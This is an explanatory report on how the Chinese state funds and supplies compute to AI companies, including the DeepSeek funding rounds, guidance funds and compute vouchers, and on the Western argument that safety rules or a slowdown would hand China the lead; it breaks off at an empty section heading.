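# China's state support for AI and the Western debate over safety rules

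## What is the dispute, and what does a reader need to know first?

The Chinese state funds AI companies, helps pay for their computing power and regulates what they may release. Politicians, company leaders and researchers in the United States and Europe cite these facts on both sides of a dispute over whether safety rules for AI developers, or a deliberate slowdown, would give China the lead in AI. The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that several of his rivals backed him, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. He and his advisers argued that China might promise restraint, break the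 promise and use the time to overtake the United States (Kelly and Feng, *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, 2026). In November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI in any form (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026).

### Models, compute and rules

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. People who say one country leads in AI usually mean that its frontier models can do things the other country's cannot yet do. Analysts call this difference the capability gap and tend to state it in months. A six-month gap would mean that Chinese models can now do what US models could do six months ago. The gap compares only the best models, so a country can be behind on this measure and still use AI in more of its factories and hospitals.

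Developers train a model by running a vast number of calculations that adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. Compute is the processing power used to train a model and to run it afterwards. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and the US company Nvidia is the leading designer of those chips. The United States and its allies use export controls to limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to such chips and machines the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and stands to gain from the controls it recommends. But RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), an analysis from a US research institute that sells no models, also lists the chip shortage among the constraints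 that even massive state support can hardly overcome.

Once a developer has trained a model, it can keep the parameters (also called weights) on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their strongest models. Or it can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall the copies afterwards, and the developer cannot see what people do with them. Several Chinese companies publish their best models this way. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes the bank JPMorgan on two releases from the summer of 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

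Safety rules are legal duties on AI developers to test, report on, secure or hold back their models. They are separate from rules about political content, of which China has many, and from pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve without stopping development. A duty to publish test results may require little more than staff time, whereas pacing is meant to slow progress. People on both sides often conflate safety rules with pacing, but a strong objection to pacing may have little force against a reporting rule.

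### Four ways to support a company

Industrial policy is government action meant to build up chosen industries through money, cheap inputs, purchasing or rules. Headline totals for China's state support for AI tend to combine kinds of support that differ widely in what they cost the state and what they do for the company.

A grant is cash that the company does not pay back. A tax break lets the company keep money it would otherwise owe, which is worth little to a start-up with no profits to tax. A cheap input is something the company needs, such as land, electricity or compute, provided below the market price. For example, Chinese local governments issue vouchers that repay part of a company's compute bill, so a company that rents more compute gets more help.

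An equity stake differs from a grant because the state gets shares in return. It usually buys them through a fund, and may later sell them at a profit or lose everything. If a city puts 100 million yuan into a start-up on terms that a private investor would also have accepted, it has given no subsidy. The investment includes a subsidy only to the extent that the city paid too much, asked for too little or took a risk that no private investor would take. Adding 100 million yuan of shares to 100 million yuan of grants therefore overstates the subsidy. Much of the Chinese state's money for AI moves through government guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds that buy stakes in companies, usually through other funds, to serve industrial goals. RAND's researchers put one national AI fund, which buys stakes in start-ups, at $8.2 billion.

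Some state support does not appear in any budget. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes purchasing mandates and informal guidance that push state-linked data centres away from Nvidia's chips and towards those of Huawei and other Chinese makers. This gives the Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers, but it leaves the data centres worse off if the chips are not as good as Nvidia's.

### Who does what in the Chinese state

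The State Council, China's executive branch, issues the large development plans. In 2025 it published *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which promotes the use of AI in almost every industry up to 2035 and favours open-source AI. Below it, three bodies matter most for companies:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the planning commission. It steers the economy as a whole, has a leading part in building out compute and, since the debut of the US chatbot ChatGPT, has coordinated AI policy across the ministries.
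- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) looks after the use of AI in industry. Organisations under it write technical standards and carry out tests.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator. It has written and enforced most of China's binding rules on AI, including the registration and testing of models before release.

This division of labour follows Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* Sheehan warns that outsiders can see little of these bodies' disputes over authority and don't know how well the NDRC's coordination works. Their responsibilities also overlap. For example, MIIT, the CAC, the NDRC and five other bodies jointly drew up the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The Communist Party has authority over all of them. The CAC is also the office of a Party commission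 chaired by Cai Qi, chief of staff to China's leader, Xi Jinping.

Provincial and city governments carry out much of China's AI policy, and they compete with one another. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe how these governments wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies to draw companies and skilled people away from rival places. Shanghai and Shenzhen run state-backed laboratories and pilot zones. China therefore has no single budget for AI support, and a sum announced by the central government may overlap with one announced by a city.

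Most of the companies that build the models are private. Yu quotes an official slogan, "the government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show".

### The 2017 plan

Accounts of Chinese AI policy usually begin with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council released in July 2017. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists an earlier three-year AI plan, issued in May 2016 by the National Development and Reform Commission, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two ministries. But the 2017 plan carried the State Council's authority and set the goal that people still cite, Chinese leadership in AI by 2030. Singer and Sheehan describe the goal as becoming "a" global leader, while RAND's researchers describe it as becoming "the" global leader, and a good deal of Western alarm depends on that difference.

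As early as November 2017, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, warned that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña and colleagues, 2025) opens with that forecast. The 2025 date has passed, and in June of that year the RAND analysis still placed China a close second.

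The plan worked mainly by redirecting existing money and officials towards a new goal. China had been building state venture capital funds since 2005, and between 2013 and 2018 it added 238 a year on average, by Singer and Sheehan's figures. After 2017 these funds turned towards AI, including in inland regions where private investors were scarce. The officials who set the goal had face recognition, speech recognition and factory automation in mind, since modern chatbots did not yet exist. The 2030 targets that RAND's researchers give are also economic: an AI industry worth $100 billion, and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries. They contrast this with Washington, where people sometimes speak of a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans in all areas. China's goal of leadership by 2030 is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that Beijing is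 racing to build artificial general intelligence.

Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen control over technology companies when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. They regulated AI very little until early 2020, cracked down on technology companies until late 2022, then relaxed after ChatGPT showed how far Chinese developers had fallen behind. Evidence about Chinese restraint, or the lack of it, can therefore go out of date within a couple of years.

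### The race argument in five premises

The race argument is the claim that Western safety rules or slowdowns would let China take the lead in AI, and that the West should therefore avoid or weaken them. Politicians tend to put it in a phrase. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, warned that "China will overlap us", as Murphy (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

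1. State support keeps Chinese developers close to the frontier.
2. China does not restrain its own developers.
3. Western safety rules cost enough time to lose the lead.
4. China would not slow down in return.
5. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks the rules reduce.

The premise about state support contains two claims, that Chinese developers are close to US developers and that the state's help is the reason. Evidence for the first doesn't establish the second, since the main reason could instead be private investment, skilled researchers or what Chinese developers learn from US models.

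Whether China restrains its AI developers depends on what counts as restraint. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on China's latest five-year plan, calls it misleading to think that China relies on subsidies while law hardly matters. Waiting for a censor's approval slows a company in the AI race as much as an equally long wait for a safety test, but either delay improves safety only if someone uses the time to make the model less dangerous.

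The claim that China would not slow down in return is a forecast about a situation that has not yet arisen. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, the US and Chinese governments had agreed in principle to coordinate on AI, with few tangible results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

Both camps see a Chinese lead in AI as dangerous, but they disagree about whether unregulated AI is more dangerous. Amodei himself wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", which drew a rebuke from China's foreign ministry, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) likewise calls a Chinese lead an alarming setback for the United States, but argues that unregulated AI is the greater threat.

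A simple formula shows how the first four premises fit together. Let *L* be the US lead in months, *w* the months by which Western rules or pacing would delay Western developers, and *c* the months that Chinese developers lose over the same period, for whatever reason. The lead afterwards is *L* − *w* + *c*. In a hypothetical example with a lead of eight months, rules that delay Western developers by three months leave the United States five months ahead even if China loses no time. A ten-month delay puts China two months ahead if China loses no time, but the US lead stays at eight months if China also loses ten. The formula is crude because a month of lead means more when models are improving quickly.

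If Chinese developers are far behind, *L* is large and the United States can adopt strict rules and stay ahead. If they are close for reasons other than state support, the race argument still holds, but the subsidies are no longer part of it. If China already holds its developers back, Western rules set Western companies back only by the difference between the two delays. If safety rules cause little delay, the argument fails against those rules but may still hold against pacing. If China would slow down in return, a joint slowdown could preserve the lead, and the difficulty would be checking that each side keeps its word. The Conversation piece raises another possibility, that slower progress in the United States would by itself slow China. That would help most if Chinese developers depend heavily on American advances, and it would require no promise from Beijing. And if a Chinese lead would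 do less harm than the risks that the rules reduce, the rules are worth adopting even if the United States loses its lead.

Some of these failures would only weaken the argument. For example, China might slow by two months when ten were needed. A failed premise also would not show that any particular safety rule is good. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects that Amodei's proposals would shield established companies from newer rivals, and that complaint does not depend on China. Someone who accepts all five premises could favor dropping the rules, but could instead favor lengthening the lead by other means, such as tighter export controls, and spending the extra months on safety.

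## How much money does the Chinese state put into AI, and how does it reach companies?

Chinese state investment funds have committed very roughly 1.3 to 1.6 trillion yuan ($180 billion to $230 billion) to AI-related companies since 2000. Adding up published figures can give totals several times larger, mostly by counting the same money twice or treating a fundraising target as spending. Companies that build frontier models also depend less on state funds than such totals suggest. DeepSeek, the best known of them, has raised about four-fifths of the money in its outside funding rounds from private companies, private investors and its own founder.

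### The main funds

| Fund | Set up | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, phase one | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
| Big Fund, phase two | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | The same |
| Big Fund, phase three | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| National AI Fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan | Early-stage companies across the AI supply chain |
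| National venture capital guidance fund | December 2025 | 100 billion yuan of central money, with a target of 1 trillion | Young companies in strategic industries |
| All government guidance funds together | By the end of 2024 | 7.7 trillion yuan committed | Many industries, and some infrastructure |

Most of these figures come from Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. The Big Fund, formally the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, is the main state fund for computer chips. The Ministry of Finance and the China Development Bank, a state lender, supplied most of its money. Phase one bought shares in companies such as SMIC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, and YMTC, which makes memory chips. Phase three alone is nearly as large as the $52.7 billion that the US CHIPS and Science Act set aside for semiconductors. Wang cautions against a direct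 comparison, because the US law offers grants and tax credits while the Big Fund buys shares. The Big Fund's size fits the finding by MERICS (2025), a German research institute, that chips receive the heaviest state support of any part of the AI industry.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Finance set up the National AI Fund days after the United States tightened its export controls on chips. The fund covers areas ranging from compute and data to robots and self-driving cars.

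The national venture capital guidance fund is broader still. Caixin Global's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025) reports that the planning commission (NDRC) and the Ministry of Finance run it, and that its targets include semiconductors and biotechnology. According to an AI-generated summary on the same page, the fund favours companies worth less than 500 million yuan and puts at most 50 million yuan (about $7 million) into each. If those limits are right, the fund cannot finance a leading model developer such as DeepSeek, which was worth more than 600 times the first limit by the middle of 2026.

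Local funds make up much of the rest. For example, Shenzhen has a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*.

### Why the figures cannot simply be added up

Adding every figure in the table, with the venture fund at its full target, gives about 9.4 trillion yuan, or $1.3 trillion. This would be a poor estimate of state support for AI. The following corrections bring it down:

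| Correction | Trillion yuan removed | Trillion yuan left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting total | | 9.45 |
| Money the venture fund still hopes to attract from others | 0.90 | 8.55 |
| National AI Fund, which took money from Big Fund phase three | 0.06 | 8.49 |
| Big Fund, probably already in the guidance fund total | 0.69 | 7.80 |
| Funds for public-private infrastructure projects | 1.26 | 6.54 |
| Money for industries other than AI | 4.9 to 5.2 | 1.3 to 1.6 |

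The venture fund's target of 1 trillion yuan covers money from local governments, state companies and private investors, so the calculation includes only the 100 billion from the central government. Wang says that the National AI Fund came partly out of the third phase of the Big Fund. Some of the AI fund's 60 billion yuan may therefore be new money, but the total would hardly change even if all of it were.

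Wang also treats the Big Fund as one of China's guidance funds, which suggests that its 687 billion yuan is already included in the 7.7 trillion. The 7.7 trillion covers 2,178 funds, some of which pay for infrastructure built jointly with private companies. Excluding those leaves 2,023 funds with 6.44 trillion yuan committed.

The last correction, for AI's share of the money, is the largest and the least certain. According to Wang, nearly a quarter of guidance fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. Two other estimates together suggest a lower share. enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of New York Times reporting, cites economists who put state-guided investment in AI companies over the same years at more than $184 billion. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* puts all government venture investment in strategic industries at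 $912 billion. If the two figures count the same funds, AI received about a fifth. Applying shares of a fifth and a quarter to 6.54 trillion yuan gives the range of 1.3 to 1.6 trillion yuan.

The amount companies have received could be well below this range, because committed capital is money that investors have promised but may pay in over many years, or never. The guidance fund total also adds up the registered capital of each fund, so it may count the same yuan twice where one fund has invested in another. But the share going to AI may have risen since 2023, and enikos.gr reports that the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions of dollars more in 2025. "AI-related" is a loose label that covers cameras, robots and factory software as well as frontier models.

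The estimate leaves out grants, tax breaks, compute vouchers, cheap electricity and state-steered bank lending. According to China Banking News, small and medium-sized technology companies owed Chinese banks 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, 21.2% more than a year earlier. Adding those loans to the total would exaggerate the state's help, since companies have to repay them. If a bank lends 100 million yuan at two percentage points below the market rate, the help is worth about 2 million yuan a year.

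### How one yuan reaches a company

Central funds rarely invest in start-ups directly. Money that the Ministry of Finance puts into the national venture fund first goes to one of three regional funds, which cover the areas around Beijing, Shanghai, and the southern cities of Guangzhou and Shenzhen. The regional fund passes it to a smaller fund, typically managed by a private venture capital firm, which buys shares in companies. Other investors add money along the way, and the national fund's target is for them to contribute nine yuan for each yuan from the central government.

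The state uses these layers because private managers know the industry better than officials do, and because a state contribution encourages other investors to join. But Wang found that guidance fund managers are often much more closely involved than most Western investors in such funds. Some require private managers to clear every decision with them, and some veto companies or pick them directly.

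The national funds nominally have 15 to 20 years to earn a return, which should suit companies that need years of research before they make a profit. Chinese leaders call this long-term funding "patient capital". But Wang reports that companies often face demands for returns within three to five years, because investors further down the funding chain have shorter deadlines.

Many local governments put pressure on companies through a reinvestment condition (*fantou*), which requires those that receive money to bring some of it back to the local economy. A city might put 100 million yuan into a fund on condition that the companies the fund backs spend 150 million in the city on offices, factories or staff. A start-up that would do better to spend the money on research elsewhere then has to open a branch it may not need.

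Officials also move between departments and places every three to five years, and their promotion depends partly on results they can show before they leave. An official who backs a ten-year research project will probably be in another job when it succeeds, so a new building or a stock market listing within three years is much more useful for their career.

The private managers also have deadlines, because Chinese venture funds have shorter lives than Western ones. They protect themselves with redemption clauses, which oblige a company to buy back an investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as a date for listing on a stock exchange. Suppose a fund pays 50 million yuan for shares in a start-up that promises to list within five years, and the contract sets simple interest of 8% a year. If the start-up misses that deadline, it owes the fund 70 million yuan.

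By Wang's figures, more than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain a redemption (buyback) clause, and the founder is personally liable in about two-thirds of cases. Some investors have pursued founders' personal assets and had those who could not pay put on a national blacklist of debtors. Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court now requires investors to use a buyback right within six months of the right taking effect. This gives them a reason to demand their money at once from struggling companies they might otherwise have given another year.

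Redemption clauses also make it harder to judge how much of the state's investment is subsidy. They require the company to repay the investment with interest if things go badly, so it resembles a loan and carries less risk for the state than ordinary equity.

State money may no longer be recognizable as such when it reaches an AI company. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, has thirteen direct shareholders in its Chinese operating company, and none of them is a government body. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced these shareholders through funds and partnerships to their ultimate owners, and found that eighteen government bodies hold 18.1% of the company. The largest of these stakes, 7.4%, belongs to the national social security fund. This is weak evidence of industrial policy, since pension funds generally buy shares to earn a return. At Zhipu, also known as Z.ai,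 government bodies hold 4.9%.

State funds have become more prominent partly because other investors left. Foreign investors took part in deals worth 54.8% of Chinese venture capital in 2018 but about 20% in 2023, according to Wang. China's crackdown on technology companies also discouraged private investors at home. Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* that by 2025 state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed in China's private equity market, up from just under 79% in 2021.

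A rising state share of AI investment can hide a fall in the total. Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than ten a year before 2018, according to figures from the data firm PitchBook cited in Lazarus (2026), *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*. But Chinese AI deals have totaled only $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, less than half of the 2021 peak. For at least some start-ups, state money has replaced private money that they would otherwise have had.

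### What the state bought in DeepSeek

DeepSeek built R1, the model that made it famous in early 2025, without outside investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for the work from the profits of his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Rising compute costs and competition for researchers made this harder to sustain, and in April 2026 the company began looking for outside money.

TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information, lists the main contributions to the deal that closed in June. Liang put in 20 billion yuan, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The retailer JD.com, the games company NetEase and the investment firm IDG Capital put in 3 billion each. The National AI Fund contributed about 1 billion. The deal was very different from the one Lazarus reported in May, which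 the Big Fund would lead and which Lazarus described as a cheque from the Chinese government.

*DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) gives slightly more precise figures, with about 980 million yuan coming from the National AI Fund out of a total of about 51 billion. The fund therefore supplied 1.9% of the money, or 3.2% excluding Liang's own contribution. In return it received 0.28% of DeepSeek, according to WireScreen. That is roughly the stake one would expect for 1 billion yuan at a valuation of more than 330 billion.

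The National AI Fund got better terms from DeepSeek than any other outside investor. The others, including Tencent, which invested ten times as much as the fund, had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They received no votes in DeepSeek and cannot sell for five years. The fund bought its shares directly, can vote them and may sell at any time.

How much influence this gives the state is hard to judge. A holder of 0.28% cannot outvote a founder who held 81.6% after the deal, and the reported terms include no board seat or veto. The National AI Fund may have received votes because its own rules did not allow it to invest through such a holding structure. At least one state investor stayed out for that reason when DeepSeek raised money again later in the year, according to *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026). Still, DeepSeek gave the fund votes that it refused to its largest outside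 investor, and the size of the fund's investment cannot explain why.

DeepSeek's second funding round brought in far more state money than the first. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that the company paused the talks in July, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks to investors. By the end of October the company had raised about 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion. The Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網, in *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*, reports that state-linked investors supplied 27% of the money in the second round, compared with 2% in the first and 18.8% across both rounds. The phone company China Mobile and the brokerage CITIC Securities each invested 8 billion yuan.

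These investors supplied about 28 billion yuan in the second round, nearly thirty times what the National AI Fund had paid in June, and received no voting rights. Those who asked for better terms were mostly told that there was no room to negotiate, 杨 reports. Liang remains firmly in control, though his stake fell to 67.4%, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026).

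It is also hard to find a subsidy in either round, because private investors wanted to buy more shares than DeepSeek would sell and accepted worse terms than the National AI Fund did. China Mobile and CITIC Securities have ordinary commercial reasons to own part of a leading AI company.

The state can influence AI companies without owning any shares in them. In late April 2026, China's top economic planning body quietly told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, not to accept US capital in funding rounds without explicit government approval. Lazarus links the instruction to Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, which had alarmed officials in Beijing. Moonshot was trying to raise $1 billion at the time, and any interested US investor had to wait for permission.

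The United States had already closed much of this route. Since January 2025, US rules have prohibited some American investments in Chinese AI and chip companies and required investors to report others. The Chinese instruction makes it even harder for developers to raise money abroad, so they depend more on investors at home, many of whom manage state capital. A tally of state funds would not include this burden, which the Chinese state has placed on its own AI companies.

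### How state money compares with private and US spending

The largest sums in Chinese AI now come from the budgets of big technology and telecom companies. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, forecasts that Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. The forecast covers capital expenditure, meaning spending on chips, data centres and other lasting equipment. The entire National AI Fund would cover less than four weeks of spending at this rate.

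The guidance funds look only a little larger beside this figure. If most of their AI money came in the decade up to 2024, they committed an average of 130 to 160 billion yuan a year, or about a sixth of what the companies plan to spend in 2026. This comparison is rough, since a fund's investment may pay for salaries as well as equipment. Part of the 932 billion yuan is also state-controlled spending, because Rhodium's survey includes the state-owned companies China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom.

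US companies spend much more. Rhodium puts investment in US data centres at around $800 billion in 2026, nearly six times the Chinese figure. Private investors put $285 billion into US AI in 2025, according to enikos.gr. This is more than the corrected estimate for Chinese state funds, which covers over two decades.

The gap is as wide for individual developers. DeepSeek raised about 156 billion yuan ($23 billion) in its two rounds. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. Even with state support, then, Chinese developers have far less money than their US rivals. The lower cost of engineers and construction in China is unlikely to make up for a sixfold difference, especially when the most advanced chips are scarce.

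### Are Chinese developers running out of money?

Several reports in late 2026 describe Chinese AI developers as short of funds. In a Fortune commentary, *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, Yap (2026) estimates that they have access to about a tenth of the money available to US companies. Spanish- and Russian-language press reports take their figures from Rhodium Group, whose analysis gives the most detailed account of the shortage.

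Rhodium finds that Chinese companies' revenue falls far short of their planned spending. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow (cash left after running costs and capital expenditure) of 170 billion yuan in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was negative 16 billion yuan. Their older businesses, such as online shopping and advertising, can cover part of the gap, but Chinese households are spending cautiously and those profits are also under pressure.

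US companies have a similar problem. The free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle dropped from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. But unlike Chinese AI companies, they can borrow heavily. They raised $163 billion in debt in those six months, mainly by selling long-term bonds. Chinese AI companies have so far made little use of bonds and depend on bank loans and share sales.

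Chinese developers also earn much less from their models than American ones. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) reports Rhodium's estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $105 billion in September, nearly ten times that of all Chinese models combined. ByteDance had about $4 billion and Alibaba $2.4 billion. Chinese revenue is lower partly because customers can run open-weight models without paying the developer, and partly because Chinese companies charge much lower prices. But it is growing quickly from this low base. Zhipu's revenue rose twentyfold between January and August, to $1.6 billion a year.

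The description "short of funds" does not fit well with DeepSeek's second funding round, in which the company raised its target from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion as investors came forward. The best-known developers can still raise large sums while investors remain enthusiastic, but that enthusiasm may be fading. China's STAR 50 index of technology shares fell 40% in less than four months, according to IANS's *China's AI-led market boom sees sharp connection due to unrealistic valuations*, a second-hand report from November whose source is sharply critical of Beijing. DeepSeek and Moonshot are both preparing to list on stock exchanges, and a long slump would reduce how much they could raise from their listings.

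Chinese AI companies have at times been limited more by the supply of chips than by money. Tencent's capital expenditure fell during 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips. Supplies improved in 2026, as SMIC made more chips and Nvidia's H200 became easier to buy. This improvement is part of the reason for the financial shortage, because companies that can get more chips need more money to pay for them.

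The state could step in if private investors lose interest. Rhodium expects that even a more aggressive state push would probably still focus on chips rather than on the companies that build frontier models. Those companies would benefit only indirectly, if Chinese chips became better, cheaper or easier to get.

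## How does the state supply computing power, and what limits it?

The Chinese state plans where data centres go, links them together, repays part of some companies' compute bills and pushes buyers towards Chinese chips. China now has plenty of data centres but too few advanced chips to put in them. About 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a US research group that tracks chips and data centres. US export controls explain much of the gap, though in 2026 the Chinese government also held up hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips at its border.

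### Eastern Data, Western Computing

China's technology companies and most of their users are in the east, while electricity is cheaper in the west. In 2021 the planning commission (NDRC) announced a plan called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" to move computing work west. Four of the plan's eight hubs serve densely populated regions: the area around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and Chengdu-Chongqing in the south-west. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou, which have more land and power to spare.

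The hubs divide the work by how quickly someone needs the result. Data centres in western China handle jobs such as backup storage and offline analysis, while those in the east run services that must respond immediately, as Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* explains. Training an AI model suits the west because a delay of a few hundredths of a second hardly matters in a job that lasts for weeks.

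State spending on these centres rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared. A Reuters review of government procurement documents, published in Malay Mail (2025), found that the state invested 24.7 billion yuan in 2024, ten times as much as in 2023. It invested another 12.4 billion yuan in roughly the first half of 2025, most of it in Xinjiang, a far-western region that is not one of the eight hubs. The 2024 total is less than 3% of what Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

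Official capacity figures are hard to interpret. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) gives a government target of 105 exaflops of AI compute for 2025, where one exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025) reports that China had already reached 788 exaflops by June 2025. A chip can do many more calculations per second at low precision than at high precision, so the sevenfold gap could arise partly because the two figures use different precisions. Analysts compare chips using Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. An H100 performs about a thousandth of an exaflop at the precision used for the 788 figure, so China's official total equals roughly 800,000 H100s.

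Some of the state's help with electricity comes through the power grid. Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda (2025), in *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, report that China has added about 50 gigawatts of generating capacity a year since 2010, compared with about one in the United States. State-owned companies paid for long power lines out of the western provinces, including some that a private investor would not have built. They completed one 1,287-mile line in under three years, while a 732-mile line in the American West took more than 15 years to reach construction. Data centres that benefit from this spending receive state support that does not appear in any AI budget. Local governments reduce the cost of electricity further with discounts on power bills. But Chinese developers lack good chips more than they lack power, and cheap electricity is of little use to a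 data centre without those chips.

### A national network for spare capacity

By June 2025 the industry ministry (MIIT) had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres. Many had capacity they could not sell, while companies elsewhere were looking for computing power. The state's National Integrated Computing Network is meant to address this by pooling the resources of public and private data centres. The ministry is working with China's three state telecom companies to connect the centres and sell their spare compute through one platform, according to GCN's *China to sell surplus data center computing power via national cloud network*.

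Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* identifies two obstacles to the network: distance, which causes delays, and the mixture of chips. Developers program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software and Huawei's with a system called CANN, so a company has to adapt a program written for one kind of chip before running it in a data centre full of the other.

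The network could help a hospital or a factory that needs a few dozen chips for a week, but it would do much less for a frontier developer. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results and sit idle when those results arrive late, so ten data centres with 1,000 spare chips each can't replace one with 10,000.

### What a compute voucher buys

Beijing sets aside 100 million yuan a year for compute vouchers that cover up to 30% of a company's costs, and Shenzhen sets aside 500 million for vouchers that cover up to 50%, according to Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*. Shanghai and Chengdu have similar programmes.

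A Shenzhen start-up that rents 4 million yuan of compute in a year and qualifies for the full 50% would get 2 million yuan back. If 250 such companies apply, their 1 billion yuan of compute purchases would use up the city's budget. At a lower rate, the same budget would subsidize more compute, but each company would get less help.

One billion yuan is about $150 million. Qian and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Shenzhen's programme could support roughly one training run of that size a year, with the developer still paying half. RAND's lowest figure for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, is $100 billion, more than 600 times the 1 billion yuan. At the rate Rhodium forecasts for 2026, Chinese companies together would spend 1 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in less than ten hours.

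Vouchers matter more to small companies that adapt an existing model for a particular use. Qian and colleagues built an economic model of this situation, in which one developer owns a large AI model and two competing companies pay the developer to train it further on their own data, such as legal documents. The companies then sell the results to consumers. More data makes a better product, but each extra batch costs more to process than the one before. When the state covers part of the developer's compute costs, the developer charges less for the extra training, the two companies use more data, and consumers get better products.

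Consumers always gain from the subsidy in this model, but their gain exceeds what the state spends only if

*c*<sub>F</sub> + 2*c*<sub>V</sub> < *ĉ*

where *c*<sub>F</sub> stands for the cost of compute, *c*<sub>V</sub> for the cost of preparing data and *ĉ* for a threshold that depends on the market. If both costs are low, a modest cut in the price of compute leads companies to use much more data. If either is high, they add only a little and their products barely improve. The state still pays its share of the whole compute bill, including the part that companies would have paid for anyway. The cost of preparing data counts twice in the formula, so cheap compute may achieve little for a company whose records are a mess.

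Vouchers should therefore become better value as compute gets cheaper, and be worst value when a chip shortage keeps it expensive. This result is theoretical and not based on data from Shenzhen or Beijing. It also counts only the benefit to consumers, whereas a city may be willing to pay for a local AI industry. The model assumes that a developer can always get more compute by paying more. If the number of good chips is fixed, vouchers mostly change who gets to use them.

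### Idle data centres

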